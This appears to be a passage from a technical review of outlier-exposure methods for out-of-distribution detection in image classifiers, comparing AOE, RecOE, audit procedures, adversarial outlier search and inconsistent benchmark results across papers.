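The uniform label gives every outlier the same target, whatever it resembles. AOE, from Wan and colleagues, builds the target from the network's own prediction by dividing the logits by a temperature $T>1$:

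$$q_T(x')=\text{softmax}\big(f(x')/T\big)$$

Suppose a classifier of trucks, cats and dogs gives a school bus the logits 3, 0 and 0, so its probability for "truck" is 0.91. With $T=2$, the softened target is 0.69 for "truck" and 0.15 for each of the other two classes, which lowers the confidence but still reflects that the bus looks more like a truck than a cat or a dog. The uniform label would give all three classes 0.33.

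The network learns $T$ during training, within limits of 1 and 10, by minimising

$$D\big(q_T(x'),\,\mathcal U\big)+D\big(\text{softmax}(f(x')),\,q_T(x')\big)$$

where $D$ measures the difference between two distributions. The first term favours a high temperature, which makes the target more even, and the second keeps the target close to the prediction. In the experiments, $T$ settled between 1.5 and 2.

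The target changes as the prediction changes. Once the model's probability of "truck" for the bus has fallen to 0.69, a temperature of 2 gives a new target of about 0.51. A prediction equals its softened version only when all the logits are equal, so with a constant temperature above 1 the method still pushes predictions towards the uniform label, but in smaller steps.

Wan and colleagues support the method with an upper bound on the separability margin, the gap between the average ID and OOD scores. The bound subtracts a term that grows with the variance of the gap between the top two logits of OOD inputs. They conclude that flattening the predictions too far reduces the margin. But if every OOD prediction were completely uniform, that variance and the subtracted term would both be zero. The average OOD score would be $1/K$, the lowest possible, so the margin would be as large as the ID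 scores allow. Any advantage of softer labels must come from how training on outliers generalizes to new inputs, which this bound doesn't describe.

The experiments follow the OpenOOD v1.5 protocol with a ResNet-18. The table shows average FPR95 for the version that learns the network and the temperature together.

| ID data | Near-OOD: uniform labels | Near-OOD: AOE | Far-OOD: uniform labels | Far-OOD: AOE |
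|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 19.8% | 17.4% | 13.1% | 10.6% |
| CIFAR-100 | 30.7% | 30.1% | 54.8% | 46.1% |
| 200 ImageNet classes | 52.6% | 50.8% | 35.2% | 33.1% |

AOE did better in every column, mostly by about two points. (The paper's abstract reports slightly larger gains in two cases because it uses the better of two training versions in each setting.) The one large gain, on far-OOD inputs with CIFAR-100, depends on the network. With a WideResNet, FPR95 fell only from 36.3% to 35.0%, and with a DenseNet from 52.3% to 50.2%.

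Part of the large gain also doesn't depend on resemblance. Random soft labels reduced the 54.8% to 50.2%, about half the reduction AOE achieved, although the results varied by four points between runs. A fixed temperature of 4.5 averaged 46.3%, almost the same as AOE, but its results varied by nearly ten points. Learning the temperature seems to reduce this variation more than it improves the average.

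AOE helps least with outliers unlike any ID class. Wan and colleagues acknowledge that the softened prediction for these outliers may already be close to uniform. On a side that the training outliers don't cover, AOE has no outliers to label.

### A subspace for each kind of data

RecOE, from Shen and colleagues, trains on the features instead of the outputs. It learns two subspaces, each made of a small number of directions in feature space, one fitted to the ID data and one to the outliers. To score an input, the method scales its feature vector to length one, subtracts the centre of the relevant group and projects the result $z$ onto the subspace. The part that the projection loses is the reconstruction error:

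$$E_j(x)=\|z_j-U_jU_j^\top z_j\|^2,\qquad S(x)=E_{\text{aux}}(x)-E_{\text{in}}(x)$$

The columns of $U_j$ are the directions of subspace $j$. An ID input should fit the ID subspace well and the outlier subspace badly, which gives a high score.

The first part of the loss reduces each group's error in its own subspace. The second penalises errors below a set margin in the other group's subspace, and the third discourages the two subspaces from sharing directions. Training changes the network's features as well as the subspaces. On CIFAR-10, removing the second part raised FPR95 from 4.4% to 29.2%, and removing the first raised it to 14.9%. The third part made little difference.

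This score behaves differently from the others in regions without training outliers. Suppose features have three coordinates, the ID subspace is the first axis, the outlier subspace is the second, and both centres are at zero. An ID feature of (1,0,0) scores 1 and an outlier feature of (0,1,0) scores −1. A feature of (0,0,1) fits neither subspace, so it scores 0. If most ID data score near 1, the detector rejects this last feature even though training included no outlier of that kind. An OOD input whose features fit the ID subspace still gets a high score, so the protection depends on unfamiliar inputs having features outside that subspace.

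The results are consistent with this explanation. With all 1,000 ImageNet classes as ID data and a pool from the larger ImageNet-21K, RecOE had an FPR95 of 36.3%, compared with 61.9% for outlier exposure. Using only the ID subspace gave 38.2%, and using only the outlier subspace gave 76.6%. On CIFAR-10, RecOE cut FPR95 from 13.8% to 4.4% and took about 18% longer to train. Most of its lead on ImageNet was on near-OOD inputs. On far-OOD inputs, Mahalanobis++, a distance-based score that needs no outlier training, had a lower FPR95 than RecOE (27.9% against 31.5%).

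RecOE's advantage shrank when Shen and colleagues drew both the ID data (100 classes) and the outliers (800 other classes) from ImageNet. Switching from outlier exposure to RecOE lowered FPR95 from 69.2% to 63.6%, but it also lowered AUROC from 85.8% to 80.8%. RecOE accepted fewer OOD inputs, but those it accepted ranked higher among the ID data. The published averages imply that a random ID input outscored an accepted OOD input about 71% of the time with RecOE and about 81% with outlier exposure.

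So which detector is better depends on the threshold. At 95% acceptance of ID data, RecOE makes fewer mistakes. A user willing to reject more ID data might do better with outlier exposure, because a higher threshold would probably remove more of the OOD inputs it accepts. An open side would also produce OOD inputs that score like typical ID data, but these averages can't show whether those inputs come from one kind of image.

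### What training on outliers costs

Outlier training can lower the classifier's accuracy on its original task, and the size of the drop depends heavily on the method. With uniform labels it is usually small. Wan and colleagues measured accuracies of 94.6% on CIFAR-10 and 76.8% on CIFAR-100, each about 0.4 points below an ordinary classifier, and AOE recovered some of that drop.

The energy loss can reduce accuracy much more. With CIFAR-10 and a WideResNet, Sharifi and colleagues found that it lowered accuracy from 94.8% to 88.2%. The gradient penalty raised it to 89.6%, but GReg+, which uses clustered outliers, reached only 83.1%. Accuracy fell less with a DenseNet, from 94.0% without outliers to 91.8% with the energy loss and 89.9% with GReg+. A detector with a lower FPR95 may therefore also mislabel several more of every hundred in-distribution images.

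Outlier exposure can also reduce a classifier's accuracy on familiar classes in unfamiliar forms, such as a noisy photograph of a truck or a cartoon of a cat. Classifiers encounter such images in use, but ordinary test accuracy can fail to reflect the drop. Li and colleagues compared two ResNet-18 networks trained on CIFAR-10, one normally and one with outlier exposure, using uniform labels on outliers from TIN-597, the outlier set in OpenOOD v1.5's CIFAR tests. Outlier exposure reduced accuracy on shifted images of the ten known classes by more than 10%. They attribute this to training the network to be uncertain over a large and varied set of inputs.

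The experiment covers one architecture, one ID dataset and one outlier pool, so the size of the drop may not carry over to other detectors. Li and colleagues also report a significant drop in accuracy on ordinary ID images, whereas Wan and colleagues found a drop of less than half a point with the same type of network, ID data and outlier pool. Differences in training may explain part of the drop in both kinds of accuracy.

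Still, the result suggests that even with better coverage, tightening the boundary conflicts with accepting unusual images of known classes, which occupy some of the space just outside the ID data. A detector whose boundary is tight on every side would reject many of these images, and training on outliers placed there could make the network less confident in labels it would otherwise get right. This is a fault if the system should still classify a blurred truck, for example, as a truck. In that case, the boundary needs to be looser in that direction.

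## Testing a detector for open stretches of boundary

An average FPR95 reveals an open stretch of boundary only if the test set includes OOD inputs from that direction. A tester can include such inputs by leaving one kind of outlier out of training and checking whether the detector still rejects it.

### Withholding one group at a time

The audit has five steps:

1. Extract features for the pool images with a network other than the detector, and divide the images into groups, for example with K-means. Remove any images of the ID classes.
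2. Withhold one group and train the detector on the rest, with the usual loss, selection rule and number of outliers.
3. Set the threshold on ID data that the network did not train on, and measure FPR95 on the withheld group.
4. Repeat for every group.
5. Compare the worst group with the average. Also compare each result with the FPR95 on fresh images from the same group when that group takes part in training.

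This procedure follows from the mechanism, and only an experiment could show how well it predicts failures in use. Yao and colleagues came close to such an experiment when they removed whole categories from their pool, but they measured the effect on standard test sets, not on the missing categories.

In the two-dimensional example, the ID data lie around (0,0) and the outlier clusters are at (4,0), (−4,0), (0,4) and (0,−4). An ideal detector trained on all four clusters accepts about 4% of new inputs from each. Trained without the cluster at (4,0), it accepts about 97% of the inputs there. With eight clusters at the same distance, one every 45°, withholding one raises the share of its inputs accepted to only about 10%, because the two neighbouring clusters close most of the gap in the boundary.

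A high figure for a withheld group means that no other outliers cover that side of the ID data. If the selection rule chose few or no outliers from the group, or if the pool had never contained it, the detector would accept similar OOD inputs as ID. The full detector, which is trained with the group included, may still detect them.

The gap between the worst group and the average has to be read alongside the average itself. With four clusters, every withheld group has an FPR95 of about 97%, so the gap is zero even though each side depends on a single cluster. A high average means that training on the other groups doesn't make up for the withheld one, and a large gap suggests that one side is weak. If a group's FPR95 is high even when it is included in training, the selection rule may be skipping it, or its images may closely resemble the ID data.

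The worst of several groups also looks bad partly by chance. If six groups each have 1,000 images and a true FPR95 of 25%, the worst result will typically be near 27%. Training adds more variation, so it is worth retraining the detector with a different random seed and testing the worst group again.

The grouping also affects the result. K-means often splits a continuous range of similar images, so some withheld images closely resemble images that remain in training. The detector therefore scores better than it would if all images of that kind were withheld. Using fewer, larger groups reduces this problem but makes the test harsher.

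Retraining takes most of the time. Jiang and colleagues report 0.384 seconds per batch for DOS on CIFAR-100. At that speed, 100 epochs take a little over eight hours, so auditing six groups would take about 50 hours.

The audit can't test the detector on kinds of OOD input that the pool lacks. For example, a pool of natural photographs has no handwritten digits to withhold, and digits were the test set on which Li and colleagues found no benefit from outlier exposure. A good result shows only that the detector generalises from some kinds of pool image to others.

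### Searching for inputs that the detector accepts

Yoon, Choi and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating Out-of-Distribution Detectors Through Adversarial Generation of Outliers*, search for the OOD images that a detector scores highest. A generator $g$ turns a short list of numbers $z$ into an image, and the search draws $z$ with probability

$$p(z)\propto e^{S(g(z))/T}$$

where $S$ is the detector's score and $T$ is a temperature. (The paper reverses the sign of the score.) Each step makes a small random change to $z$. The search always keeps a change that raises the score and sometimes keeps one that lowers it, which helps it escape from places where every small change makes the score worse. It needs only the detector's scores, not its gradients.

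They used three generators. The first rotates, shifts, scales and shears a real OOD image, and the second changes its brightness, contrast, saturation and hue. The third is StyleGAN2, an image-generating network they trained on the OOD test set to produce new images of the same kind.

With CIFAR-10 as ID data, they ran 5,000 searches of 2,000 steps for each detector and generator and took the highest-scoring image from each. The table shows AUROC with house numbers as the OOD inputs. The small pixel changes come from a separate attack that could alter each pixel by at most 1% of its range. The CSI detector trains without an auxiliary pool.

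| House numbers in the test | Outlier exposure | ATOM | CSI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary test images | 99.7% | 99.6% | 99.8% |
| Small pixel changes | 56.6% | 99.2% | 63.0% |
| Rotation, shift, scale and shear | 75.1% | 90.8% | 94.0% |
| Colour changes | 95.3% | 97.4% | 99.2% |
| New images from StyleGAN2 | 62.0% | 61.6% | 89.3% |

On the ordinary test images, the three detectors performed almost identically. ATOM resisted small pixel changes, as expected from a method that trains on slightly altered outliers, but it did as badly as outlier exposure on the generated house numbers. CSI did much better on those images, though with photographs of faces as the OOD inputs, its AUROC fell from 89.0% to 48.4%.

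These figures measure the worst case each search found, so they don't show how often a detector fails in ordinary use. One bad image in 2,000 attempts can be enough to produce a poor result. For outlier exposure, the highest-scoring generated house number scored higher than about 82% of the CIFAR-10 test images. The highest-scoring real house number scored higher than about 44% of them, so the original test set contained a clear failure despite the AUROC of 99.7%.

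Different detectors failed on different images. For example, a detector using Mahalanobis distance tended to accept pink and cyan images. Outlier exposure and CSI each rejected the other's worst cases, so those images could be distinguished from ID data. Detectors with similar designs failed on more of the same images.

The search can still miss an open side of the boundary. A generator trained on house numbers produces only house numbers, so it can't reveal that the detector accepts textures. A tester could look for such gaps by training a generator on each feature group, running the same number of searches with each, and comparing how many end above the threshold. Yoon and colleagues expect the method to improve with better generators, and the diffusion models now used to produce training outliers are obvious candidates. If the OOD images resemble the ID data, someone must also inspect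 what the search finds, because the generator may have produced an image that belongs to a trained class.

### Results on near-OOD and far-OOD inputs

Benchmarks can include kinds of input that the pool of training outliers lacks. The OpenOOD v1.5 test sets, from 2023, have a fixed division between near-OOD and far-OOD inputs. Wan and colleagues trained a uniform-label detector with CIFAR-100 as ID data, and it did much worse on the far-OOD inputs than on the near-OOD ones. In runs by Yao and colleagues with 200 ImageNet classes, outlier exposure likewise helped on near-OOD inputs but not on far-OOD ones.

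Both results fit the coverage explanation. The outliers were photographs from ImageNet categories, which resemble the near-OOD test sets more than they resemble digits or textures. A detector trained on outliers can therefore perform worse on inputs that are very different from the in-distribution data than on inputs that are similar to it.

Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts*, replace the fixed division with measured distances. They use four measures to compare each OOD dataset with the ID data in CLIP's feature space, and cluster the results into near, mid and far groups. The grouping depends on the ID data. For example, images of house numbers are mid-distance from CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 but far from TinyImageNet. On three of the four measures, the datasets rank in much the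 same order across three versions of CLIP.

The benchmark covers four ID datasets, two main network architectures and three training methods. No family of scores did best in every setting. On convolutional networks, scores that use the margin between classes were strongest on near-OOD inputs, and scores that use the geometry of the features became more competitive on inputs farther from the ID data. On fine-tuned vision transformers, the best scores were mostly those that measure how poorly a low-dimensional reconstruction fits an input's features.

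Which scores worked best also depended on how tightly the network clustered its training features. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier used eight measurements of this clustering to shortlist scores for a new network without any OOD data. The shortlists reduced the average shortfall from the ideal choice by 55–80% compared with always using the best single score.

None of the three training methods uses outliers, so the study can't show how outlier-trained detectors behave at each distance. It also ranks detectors by how many errors remain as a system rejects its least confident inputs, a measure that isn't comparable with FPR95. The distances could still help with an audit, because if a detector rejects one mid-distance group and accepts another, distance is unlikely to be the reason.

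*Beyond Toy Benchmarks* includes outlier-trained detectors. The ID data are 15,675 photographs of apple leaves in five classes, one for healthy leaves and four for diseases. The outliers are 1,600 images from ImageNet-O, which contains unfamiliar objects that ImageNet classifiers confidently mislabel. Every network starts as a ResNet-18 pretrained on ImageNet. The table gives FPR95 for far-OOD inputs (cars and textures) and near-OOD inputs (flowers).

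| Training | Cars | Textures | Flowers |
|---|---|---|---|
| No outliers, softmax | 100% | 94.2% | 100% |
| No outliers, a separate yes-or-no output for each class | 90.4% | 66.0% | 74.5% |
| Outliers, uniform labels | 55.1% | 27.6% | 84.7% |
| Outliers, energy loss | 30.6% | 23.1% | 21.2% |
| Outliers, absent category | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.1% |

The far-OOD cars were harder to reject than the flowers for two of the five networks, so how distant images seem to a person is a poor guide to whether a network will reject them. With the same outliers, training with the energy loss led to a quarter as many accepted flowers as training with uniform labels. Balanced accuracy on the leaves was 92.3% with the energy loss, compared with 93.4% for the softmax baseline.

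The comparison with the absent-category network is fairer than the paper suggests. The paper treats that network's result as an upper bound because its training data marked which images were OOD, but so did the training data for the uniform-label and energy networks, and none of the test sets appeared in training. However, the absent-category network was trained with outliers from the start, while the other two were finished classifiers fine-tuned with outliers.

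The result may be near-perfect because the task is easy. All the ID images are leaves from one collection, while the outliers and test images are general photographs. Leaves from another crop, or apple leaves with an unfamiliar disease, would be a harder test and are more likely to appear in an orchard.

A high FPR95 in this study didn't always mean that the features of ID and OOD images overlapped. For the network trained without outliers, the softmax score separated flowers from leaves about as poorly as guessing, while a score based on the distance to the nearest training features reached an AUROC of 81%. (The paper gives the softmax AUROC as 41.5% in one place and 58% in another.) The energy loss raised the distance-based AUROC to 98%, so it improved the features as well as the score.

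### Strong pretrained models

Pretraining reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. The leaf classifier started from ImageNet weights and still accepted every car when trained without outliers. The gap between greedy sampling and DOS was 32 percentage points in a network trained from scratch, and it fell to four when Jiang and colleagues fine-tuned the much stronger CLIP on ten ImageNet classes. The ratio hardly changed, as greedy sampling let through 2.5 times as many OOD inputs as DOS in the first network and 2.2 times as many in CLIP.

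The CLIP test covers only ten ID classes and four sets of photographs. CLIP was trained on a vast number of web images, probably including many like those in the test, so inputs that are rare on the web might expose larger gaps. An audit of a pretrained detector should include some rare inputs, such as images from a specialised instrument.

### Why results from different papers aren't comparable

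Two papers report very different results for NTOM, the version of greedy sampling without adversarial training. With CIFAR-100 as ID data and the shrunken ImageNet pool, its average FPR95 is 8.0% in the paper by Jiang and colleagues and 18.8% in that by Yao and colleagues. Both use a DenseNet-101, 100 epochs of training and test sets with the same six names. The variation between Yao and colleagues' runs was less than one percentage point, so chance doesn't explain the difference.

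Several settings do differ:

| Setting | Jiang and colleagues | Yao and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| ID images per batch | 64 | 128 |
| Epochs at which the learning rate falls | 75 and 90 | 50, 75 and 90 |
| Cropped LSUN scenes | Centre-clipped to remove black borders | Random crops, with no mention of clipping |
| Places365 scenes | A fixed list from an earlier paper | 10,000 chosen at random |

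Yao and colleagues also took some of their baseline results from the POEM paper, in which Ming and colleagues report a relative improvement of 24.2% over greedy sampling. If POEM's FPR95 in that paper was the 15.1% that Yao and colleagues list, greedy sampling scored about 20%, which is much closer to 18.8% than to 8.0%.

The LSUN crops probably don't explain most of the gap. Jiang and colleagues' NTOM detector accepted 0.3% of them. If its other five results stayed the same, it would have to accept about 65% of the crops to raise the average to 18.8%. The two samples of Places365 should also give similar results if both are representative. The training settings are therefore more likely causes, but neither paper tests them one at a time.

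No single correction would make the two sets of results match. The next table includes CCU, a method trained with outliers and designed to keep confidence low far from the training data.

| Method | FPR95 in Jiang and colleagues | FPR95 in Yao and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| POEM | 6.9% | 15.1% |
| NTOM | 8.0% | 18.8% |
| Energy loss, random outliers | 9.4% | 19.3% |
| Uniform labels, random outliers | 10.0% | 19.5% |
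| CCU | 43.0% | 19.3% |

The first four methods rank in the same order in both papers, although their error rates are about twice as high in the second. CCU's error rate is lower in the second paper, where it is about the same as that of random outliers, after being by far the worst of the five in the first.

Comparing results across the two papers can therefore reverse a conclusion. Yao and colleagues report an FPR95 of 8.5% for diverseMix, which looks slightly worse than the 8.0% for NTOM in the other paper. But in their own experiments, diverseMix accepted fewer than half as many OOD inputs as NTOM. The safest comparison uses results that one group produced with the same code, data and training schedule, so anyone proposing a new method should rerun the older ones.

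### When the pool doesn't match deployment

Even a carefully controlled benchmark can't show whether the pool resembles the OOD inputs that a detector will encounter in use. *AP-OOD* warns that the choice of outliers determines the shape of the boundary, so a pool that differs from those inputs may produce a boundary that doesn't suit the task. It adds that most plausible OOD inputs remain untested, so it is unclear how well results on a few datasets generalize.

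A tester can find a mismatch using inputs from actual use without labelling all of them. The tester extracts their features with the same network used to group the pool, then assigns each input to its nearest group. Inputs that lie far from every group, or in groups with few pool images, are worth inspecting. They may be unusual ID images or OOD inputs of a kind that the pool lacks.

A person should also inspect a random sample of accepted inputs. If a sample of 300 contains no OOD inputs, they probably make up less than 1% of all accepted inputs. Calculating FPR95 would also require knowing how many OOD inputs the detector rejected. A random sample can miss a rare kind of OOD input that the detector always accepts, so it makes sense to draw some inputs from every feature group.

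Another option is to train on the unlabelled inputs themselves, as WOODS (2022) does. It learns from "wild" data, an unlabelled mixture of ID and OOD inputs that a system collects in use. It is trained to reject as much of the mixture as possible while still accepting most known ID data and classifying it accurately. In *Beyond Toy Benchmarks*, WOODS accepted 85.8% of the cars and 84.7% of the flowers, far more than the energy loss did. It was also hard to train, and validation accuracy fell by 20% with the first settings.

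However, that test couldn't show the main advantage of wild data, because the OOD part of its mixture was the same set of ImageNet-O images that the other methods used as outliers. Only the leaf photographs came from an orchard. A fairer test would include OOD images from orchard cameras in the mixture and measure FPR95 on OOD images the same cameras recorded later.
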